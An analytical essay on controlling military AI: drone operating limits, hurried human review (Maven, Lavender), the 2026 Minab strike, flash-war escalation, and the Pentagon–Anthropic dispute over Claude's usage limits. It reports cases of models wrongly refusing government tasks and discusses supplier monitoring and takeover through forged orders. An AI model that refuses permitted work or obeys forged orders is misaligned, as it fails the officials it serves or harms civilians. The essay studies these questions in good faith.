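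Machines may also be better than soldiers at obeying simple limits. A drone won't chase a retreating patrol over a border out of anger or to avenge a dead friend. Engineers can put the limit in a small, ordinary program, separate from the AI that recognises targets, that blocks weapon release outside certain coordinates. They can check such a program far more thoroughly than they can check image recognition. However, the program relies on accurate position data, and an enemy may jam or fake the satellite signals that provide it.

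Operating limits also reduce the harm from remaining mistakes. If a drone picks the wrong target 2 percent of the time, it will attack one wrong target on average in a mission of 50 attacks, but only 0.06 on average if it is limited to three attacks. A military can therefore get fairly controllable effects from a weapon with mediocre judgment if it accepts that the weapon will do less.

This works only for limits that engineers can write down as numbers. Following an order to stop once the opponent has complied still takes political judgment. A language model could attempt that judgment, but its advice would again be unstable.

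Lindsay argues that AI is good at filling in missing information when it has plenty of data and people agree on what they want. Businesses can often meet both conditions, but in war data are scarce, conditions change quickly, and people argue about the aims. He therefore expects AI to do best in the most bureaucratic parts of an armed force, such as logistics, personnel and some intelligence analysis. Models have become far more capable since he wrote this in 2023, but they still have very few wars to learn from.

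Lindsay also notes that the two sides in a limited war constrain each other more than they would in an all-out war, through geography, shared practices and rules that both recognise. These constraints make the conflict more orderly, which should make it easier to automate. If so, AI may be most controllable in some of the wars where governments have the strongest reason to want control.

Current AI systems could probably calibrate force best along a long-established ceasefire line. Suppose two armies have watched the same valley for 20 years. Both have thousands of hours of recordings of ordinary patrols, and both know that crossing the stream counts as an attack. A drone could learn what is normal there, and engineers could test it where it will be used. None of this would be available in the first week of a naval crisis between two powers that have never fought each other at sea. Neither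 side would know the other's limits, and the drones would have learned from exercises in which their own sailors played the enemy.

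## Which battlefield conditions push forces towards speed and autonomy?

Even if an army's drones obey every order, nobody may have time to give one in battle. Approving a shot takes a few seconds, a working link and a person who is free to look at the target. Fast missiles leave too little time, jamming breaks the link, and a long list of targets leaves too few people to check each one. Commanders also fear losing to a rival that has stopped waiting for approval.

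### Half a minute to decide

A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in about 33 seconds. Suppose a ship's radar first detects it at that distance, the launcher needs 3 seconds to fire, and the interceptor needs another 12 to reach the missile. The crew then has at most 18 seconds to notice the alert, decide whether it is real and fire, and less if several missiles arrive together.

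Armed forces automated air and missile defence decades ago. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot among weapons that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. It says the older systems run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can usually work out afterwards why one fired.

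The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed the dangers of this automation. The Patriot that killed two British airmen that March had classified their Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited a little longer. On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American Hornet and killed its pilot. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile and readied their launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

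The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the campaign but only nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in every 20,000 flights, but the true error rate was probably higher because many of those flights never came near a Patriot. A weapon needs to be extremely accurate when threats are rare and the sky is full of friendly aircraft.

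Not firing can also kill people. In February 1991 a Patriot failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Automatic missile defence may therefore have been the right choice in 2003 despite the losses. But the Patriot operators who killed the Tornado's crew had a minute, which was enough time for a better check than the one they made.

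### When jamming cuts the link

In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals along the front. A small attack drone is most likely to lose contact near the end of its flight, when it drops behind trees or buildings and approaches the jammers protecting its target. One remedy is software that takes over the final approach. The pilot flies most of the way and marks a target on the screen, and the drone keeps aiming at it after the pilot loses the picture. If the software takes control 300 metres from the target, a drone travelling at 30 metres per second flies without the pilot for 10 seconds.

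The pilot still chooses the target and gives up the ability to call off the attack only for those 10 seconds. This is a much smaller loss of control than releasing a drone to search a district for hours.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that removing the need for constant manual control could raise the share of successful strikes from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. Yet she estimated that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were equipped with AI. The proportion of drones with AI has very likely grown since, but reliable current figures are hard to find.

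Finding targets seems to be harder than following them. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting missed more than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporters said it left the final step of a strike to a person because the risk of hitting civilians was too high. Companies have commercial reasons to sound responsible, but camouflage also gives them a practical reason to keep a person involved.

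Soldiers have also found a way to keep the link between pilot and drone. Since 2024, both armies have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, often for 10 kilometres or more, which radio jammers can't affect. The spool reduces the weight of explosives a drone can carry, and the fibre can snag or break. The armies' willingness to accept these drawbacks is good evidence that they want control, but not much evidence that they want it for coercion. A pilot wants the fibre mainly to hit the target, and would want it just as much in a war with no bargaining.

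Some missions are too long for a drone to use a fibre-optic control cable. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the loss of a communications link the strongest operational case for autonomy, because without autonomy the drone may do nothing. It adds that unintended attacks and escalation are also most likely in this situation, since nobody can intervene.

### More targets than reviewers

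Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee that intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could search the video and alert analysts to anything interesting. The resulting Maven Smart System now helps officers choose targets and plan strikes, but software that finds targets faster also gives people more targets to check.

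If a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift without breaks, they have 14,400 minutes a day between them. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 14.4 minutes of one person's attention. If it proposes 5,000, each gets 2.9 minutes.

Suppose also that 5 percent of the proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors with 14 minutes per target but only 20 percent with 3 minutes. On a day with 1,000 targets, 10 of the 50 errors get through. On a day with 5,000 targets, 200 of the 250 get through. The headquarters attacks about five times as many targets but makes twenty times as many mistakes. The catch rates are invented, but mistakes will grow faster than attacks whenever reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as they hurry.

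Human review becomes nominal when a person approves each attack but has little chance of noticing a mistake. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted anonymous intelligence officers who said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked for attack in Gaza. They said they mostly checked that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently, so the account remains an allegation.

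Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might let an operator stop an obviously wrong shot, but it would do almost nothing to help one check whether a building is still a barracks.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total had reached 13,000 after a month.

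Officials have confirmed that AI contributed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to a sworn Pentagon declaration from June, described in Just Security, a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Cooper has also said that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to a panel transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

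Two thousand targets in four days is 500 a day, which would give each of the 20 reviewers in the example almost 29 minutes per target. Outsiders don't know how many people actually reviewed the targets or how long they took. Planners had prepared some of the targets years earlier, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how quickly they chose targets.

One of those older targets was in Minab, a town in southern Iran, where missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on the first day. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

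The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it has made no public finding about the cause. However, a preliminary military inquiry concluded that American forces had carried out the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

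Nearly all accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), an analyst raised doubts as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the school as a target.

Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports a more serious allegation from anonymous sources, who told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

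Officials disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school. Those who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people using old information. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reports that officials involved in the unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with stale intelligence and staff cuts. Both accounts could be true, since people may have left a wrong record in the database and officers may then have trusted software that passed it along. Nobody has published evidence that an AI system chose the school by itself.

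More time per target would probably not have saved the school unless reviewers had used it to check newer evidence. Semafor points out that recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who saw only the old record had little reason to doubt it and could have approved the strike even after an hour of careful review.

This is also a problem for the main legislative response. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The outdated database was a non-AI source, so the bill could have caught the mistake only if it also required the source to be recent.

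Since the strike, the military has made dozens of modifications to Maven, The Yeshiva World reports. The system can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the underlying databases. Staff also have to do more to refresh old targets before a strike. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Minab seems to have created some demand for these features, though more likely because of law, conscience and public anger than because of bargaining with Iran.

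Critics raised the issue in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups and research institutes and none from the Pentagon. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Their warning is consistent with the calculations about hurried review, but it was expert opinion and did not establish what happened at Minab.

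### Fear that the rival will delegate first

In March 2016 Bob Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote him as evidence that a race for speed could lead a government to give up its intended restraint.

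A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose two rivals are fighting over a prize worth 100, and each can wait for human approval or delegate decisions to machines. If only one side delegates, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent, but the conflict is more likely to escalate if either side delegates. The last two columns give the average result for "our" side, depending on how much it would lose in an escalation.

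| Who delegates | Our chance of winning | Chance of escalation | Result if escalation costs 200 | Result if escalation costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 2% | 46 | 30 |
| Only us | 65% | 5% | 55 | 15 |
| Only the rival | 35% | 5% | 25 | −15 |
| Both | 50% | 10% | 30 | −50 |

If escalation means a loss of 200, our side does better by delegating, whether or not the rival delegates. The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 30, although both would have got 46 by waiting. If the loss is 1,000, our side does better by waiting even when the rival delegates. Rivalry is therefore a weaker reason to give up control when the conflict could become a disaster, provided leaders recognise that delegation makes disaster more likely.

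An agreement to wait would help in the first case, but it would be hard to check. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and that the only difference may be a box that someone ticks on a screen. They propose that weapons carry sealed records of the data passing between machine and operator, which investigators could examine after a suspicious attack.

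Without reliable information, governments tend to assume the worst. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* states that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing humans with AI, although many Chinese specialists have written about such qualms. Americans made a similar mistake around 1960, when many believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. An intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25.

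Rivalry has clearly affected American purchases. In August 2023 Hicks announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years and offset China's larger forces. It reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead". He had already ranked slowness as the greater risk in his January memo. But Replicator's drones remained subject to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

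### When is control worth the delay?

These pressures all raise the cost of waiting, but waiting can still be right. Control is worth its delay while the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected loss from acting late:

$$m \, r \, W > d \, L$$

Here $m$ is the chance that a proposed attack is a mistake, $r$ is the share of mistakes that a human check catches, and $W$ is the loss from a mistaken attack. The delay raises the chance of suffering a loss by $d$, and $L$ is the size of that loss.

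Suppose first that two navies in a limited war are in a standoff over a reef, and a patrol ship's software proposes firing on an approaching boat. There is a 5 percent chance that the boat is harmless, and an officer who takes 30 seconds to check would recognize a harmless boat 80 percent of the time. The government puts the loss from sinking a harmless boat at 1,000, because it could widen the war. The check therefore prevents an expected loss of $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 40$. The delay adds a 10 percent chance of losing the ship, which is worth 100, so it adds an expected loss of only 10, and the officer should check.

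A year later the same two countries are fighting an all-out war. The software is just as accurate and the officer just as careful, but a mistaken attack can no longer widen the war much, so the government puts the loss from one at 50. The enemy also fires on sight, so the 30-second delay for the officer's check adds a 30 percent chance of losing the ship. The check prevents an expected loss of only 2 but adds one of 30, so the ship should fire at once.

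The result reversed because the stakes of a mistake fell and waiting became more dangerous. The lower figure of 50 is the government's valuation, which the people in the boat would be unlikely to share. The law of war also requires precautions in every kind of war, regardless of the calculation.

The type of weapon can matter more than the type of war. If a missile is about to hit the ship during the limited war, waiting might add a 90 percent chance of losing it. That is an expected loss of 90, which is more than the 40 that the check prevents, so automatic defence makes sense even in a small conflict. Launching a nuclear weapon by mistake could be catastrophic even during an all-out conventional war, so waiting is still valuable before a nuclear launch.

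Under nominal review, where reviewers approve everything, $r$ is zero, so the left side of the formula is also zero, but the delay still does some harm. The force would do better to give reviewers enough time and current information, or to admit that the machine is deciding and set tighter limits for it.

### When both sides are fast

A fast system can change the enemy's behaviour, which the rule treats as fixed. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous drones close together in a crisis. Each has to react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk losing its drones. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden turn or a malfunction could make one swarm fire, and the other would fire back before anyone understood what had happened.

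False alarms could be frequent even with good equipment. Suppose each side has 200 drones, and each drone wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 hours of operation. Together they would produce a false alarm about every 25 hours, or nearly seven in a week-long standoff. If people check the alarms, most will probably not lead to fighting, but drones that respond automatically could start a battle at the first one.

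Officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War had at least a few minutes to find the mistake, but there would be no time to do this with two swarms a kilometre apart.

Scharre calls the danger a "flash war", after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent before they recovered most of the loss within the hour. The recovery began after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Exchanges can impose such pauses on all traders, but nobody can impose one on two hostile navies, and a navy that pauses alone may lose its drones.

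The evidence for a flash war is still mostly analogy, plus RAND's wargame, in which fast autonomous systems escalated unexpectedly. Altmann and Sauer also accept that a flash war requires both sides to have autonomous weapons, so an army that uses a swarm against an enemy with rifles won't start one, though it may make other errors.

### How much is speed worth?

Faster decisions do help against some targets. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill, largely because the crews could fire and drive away within minutes. Finding a launcher five minutes sooner might have let aircraft hit it before it moved.

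If planners had taken the Minab site off the first day's list until someone had checked a recent photograph, the worst military result would probably have been a strike on a real naval facility one day late, because a building can't move. Surprise on the first day of a war matters mainly for strikes on leaders, aircraft and launchers that can move. By the decision rule, the check was worth making even if the chance of a mistake was very small.

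Faster approval may also do little to shorten the whole operation. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour, so it takes about an hour to reach a target 880 kilometres away. Cutting a 15-minute review to one minute reduces the time between proposal and impact from 75 minutes to 61, or by less than a fifth.

The Iran war shows that striking quickly may contribute little to the political result. American and Israeli forces killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei within 24 hours, but his son took over. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Yet in late November, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces and that few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale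 with military victory".

One war is not enough evidence to answer the question. A slower campaign might have gone worse, and American losses might have been higher if Iran had had more time to launch missiles. But Schelling's point that governments respond slowly still applies when the attacker has better software. After the first week, the limiting factor was probably Tehran's willingness to settle, which Maven could not speed up.

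Moving fast can also prevent an army from learning. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, commanders had not ordered the usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers still choosing targets. A US official disputed this, saying the independent investigation had replaced the review. Either way, the strikes went on for months without the lessons becoming widely available.

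### Do limits set in advance preserve control?

As a compromise, people can set operating limits in advance and let the weapon work at its own speed within them. This keeps some human control and moves the rest to before the attack. Whether that is good enough depends largely on how much can change between the decision and the attack.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each hour that the government will want to stop the operation, perhaps because the opponent has made an offer. The chance of this happening while a weapon is active is 0.7 percent over forty minutes, 6 percent over six hours and more than 99.9 percent over a month. A drone with a forty-minute limit is therefore nearly as useful as one that can be recalled to a government using force to coerce an opponent, but a mine that stays active for a month is not. Even forty minutes may be too long near the deadline of an ultimatum,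 when an offer is much more likely.

Limits can also slow an exchange between two swarms. If each drone is capped at three shots, 200 drones could still fire 600 times before anybody intervened. A navy worried about a flash war would therefore have to cap the whole swarm, for example at ten shots, after which every drone has to withdraw and wait for orders. The navy might lose some drones during the pause. That risk is often acceptable in a limited war, but few admirals would take it in an all-out war.

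A force that sets limits on its drones also has to decide whether a drone that loses contact should return, circle for a while or carry on within those limits. Returning is safest in a crisis, but it lets the enemy stop an attack just by jamming. An admiral might therefore order drones to return if they lose contact before fighting starts, and to carry on if they lose it after.

But limits on a weapon don't help if the people who set them are wrong about the target. The missiles that hit the school at Minab probably stayed within every limit of time, area and number that planners had set. Some Tomahawks can accept a new target in flight, but nobody at headquarters knew of a reason to send a new one.

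## Who is meant to hold the control: the commander, the state or the supplier?

Several parties may want to set a weapon's limits. A pilot may want to ignore a drone's boundary when he sees a better target beyond it. A president may want to be able to stop every drone from Washington, and the company that trained the software may want to forbid some uses. A system can obey one of them without obeying the others. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons, for instance, gave the president more control by taking some away from the officers who held the weapons.

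Officials who ask for controllable military AI mostly want AI that obeys them. Obedience covers much of what a coercer needs, such as a drone that stops when ordered to. But it doesn't cover limits set by an outsider. In 2026 the Pentagon banned one of its own AI suppliers over two such limits.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

The supplier was Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

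That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit on military use and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its limits but still barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had no interest in either. If that was true, the two sides largely agreed on how the military should use Claude but disagreed about who could rule out a use.

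On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. Yet the next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the label, emailed Anthropic about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

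The Pentagon took a risk by doing this, because Claude was then the only AI system running in its classified cloud, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Hegseth reduced the disruption by allowing six months for the switch, but he was still willing to give up a model whose abilities he had called "exquisite". That willingness is fairly strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted freedom from a supplier's limits.

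### The case against a supplier's veto

A commander needs to know before an operation that his tools will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A ship's crew with 18 seconds to fire would not have time to make that call.

Michael also pointed to an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to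 that use of Claude, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

Restrictions inside the model are a more practical worry. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users asked for. If a headquarters sends a model 2,000 requests a day and the model wrongly refuses one in 1,000, that makes two wrongful refusals a day. Planners can work around that number, but one of the refusals might come while the model is helping to direct drones.

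The Pentagon's strongest argument is probably about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a company whose terms of service rule out an operation. The company might also add new terms later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

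### The case for the company's limits

Anthropic cited reliability as the reason for its limit on autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A developer sees far more of its model's mistakes than any single customer does. The wargames and benchmarks in which models gave inconsistent advice on escalation also suggest that caution was reasonable.

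Aircraft makers similarly tell pilots how fast a plane can safely fly, which isn't usually considered a veto. But an air force can decide to exceed that limit in an emergency, while Anthropic's terms didn't let the Pentagon decide to exceed the company's limit. The Pentagon's own tests should also catch an unreliable model, so how much the company's limit adds depends on how much one trusts those tests, and the Pentagon has cut the office that judges many of them.

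The argument for limiting surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more dangerous. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the government can buy some records of people's movements from data brokers. A team of analysts might use these records to follow a few hundred people, while software could follow millions.

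Congress is the obvious body to fix a gap in the law, but Amodei's best reply is that Congress is slow and the models already exist. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it wasn't trying to stop the military from doing these things with someone else's model.

### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had applied the label under two procurement laws, and a different court reviewed each use. On 27 August Lin struck down the label under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to suspect sabotage by a company that had stated its limits openly, and concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's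 order to contractors. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law behind it, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions.

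The judges also differed over what controlling a model involves. Lin focused on the model in use. Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

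The appeals court's majority focused on the next version of Claude, because Anthropic shapes how the model behaves each time it trains a new one, and the Pentagon can't keep using systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The Pentagon seems to have full control over the copy of a model it has today, but to depend over several years on whoever trains the replacement. Its best protection is to test each new version carefully and keep the old one if it finds a problem. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release weakens that protection and so gives suppliers more influence over what the military uses.

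Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said at the May hearing that the Pentagon was worried because the model is unpredictable. But Axios notes that other companies' models are opaque too, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

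### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly just accepted the "all lawful uses" term for classified work.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and published part of the text. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is looser than Anthropic's ban, because Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI said the contract held the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen the limit.

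OpenAI also said that it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo. But if OpenAI described them correctly, it kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude. The Pentagon apparently objected less to a supplier's software than to a contract that openly ruled out some lawful uses.

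Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allows "any lawful government purpose". According to reports, it states that the models aren't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no power to veto lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

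The September ruling may make suppliers less open about their models' weaknesses. Under the majority's reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain requests could be a supply chain risk even if it discloses the refusals publicly. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A company that discovers its model is bad at telling soldiers from civilians might therefore describe the problem vaguely instead of forbidding the model's use for that task. The Pentagon would then know less about what its systems will do, and commanders need that knowledge to calibrate force.

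### When refusal is useful

If a government plans to destroy one radar as a warning, a model that refuses to help spoils the plan about as much as a model that targets three. The case for calibrated force therefore supports the Pentagon's wish for obedient models, at least when the Pentagon's orders are sound.

Refusal helps when an order is unlawful, mistaken or forged. If an enemy steals an officer's login and orders 40 drones to attack a neutral port, drones that obey any correctly signed order will attack. Rejecting targets outside the campaign's limits would prevent this, so some capacity to refuse also protects a system against takeover.

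A clause allowing "any lawful use" also does not specify who checks that a use is lawful. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. If software carries out part of an order and never refuses, the remaining people have to catch every unlawful request, and they may have only three minutes for each target.

As a compromise, a model could pause on an unusual order and ask a more senior officer to confirm it. This would take time, so it would suit planning better than missile defence. But it would keep the final decision with accountable officials, which meets the Pentagon's strongest objection, and give somebody a chance to notice a mistake. It would not satisfy a company that thinks some lawful orders are wrong, because the senior officer could confirm them.

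### Does military demand produce more controllable AI?

Paul Scharre argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that armed forces will need rules for AI because they want weapons that work as intended. He writes that after the Patriot air defense system shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the American military effectively stopped using the system for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Companies that want to sell weapons therefore have reason to make them trustworthy.

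The Pentagon's AI contract terms give a more mixed picture. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the January memo's primary criteria for buying AI models are how quickly the Pentagon can deploy the newest ones and how they score on new tests of "objectivity". The memo did not list being predictable or easy to stop as a primary criterion. The law firm suggests that suppliers may need separate products for military and civilian customers.

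Anthropic had already made Claude Gov, a version for national-security users with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Claude Gov's monitoring software scores requests for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Military demand had shifted control of Claude away from Anthropic and toward the Pentagon.

| Trait | Who wants it | What the Pentagon's purchasing does |
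|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Almost any operator | Tests each version, but wants new ones within 30 days |
| Shutdown | Almost any operator | Wants the power for itself and denies it to suppliers |
| Security against tampering | Almost any operator | Requires demanding certification |
| Refusal of some requests | Developers, and some users | Rules out limits on lawful uses |
| Monitoring by the supplier | Developers | Accepted a version that tells the supplier nothing |

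The evidence is strongest on security. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and Claude needed separate certification for sensitive but unclassified work. Before approving a new version, evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic responds to their feedback, which gives the Pentagon a way to press for better behaviour. But the public record doesn't show whether evaluators test that a model gives consistent advice in a crisis.

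Military research money has gone into making AI more understandable and harder to fool. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme on explainable AI in 2017. A later programme on protecting AI from deception released free tools that civilian developers can also use. However, the main technique for getting chatbots to follow instructions, training them on people's ratings of their answers, came from company laboratories, not weapons programmes.

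The Pentagon's direct spending probably gives it limited influence over the largest developers. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company told the court that the label and the wider bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times as much. The government's leverage therefore came mainly from its power to frighten away other customers. Anthropic kept its two limits anyway, and the Pentagon turned to suppliers that would accept its terms. So far, the Pentagon's demands seem to have changed which models it buys more than how developers build them, although Google's reported promise to adjust its filters suggests that they could come to affect development too.
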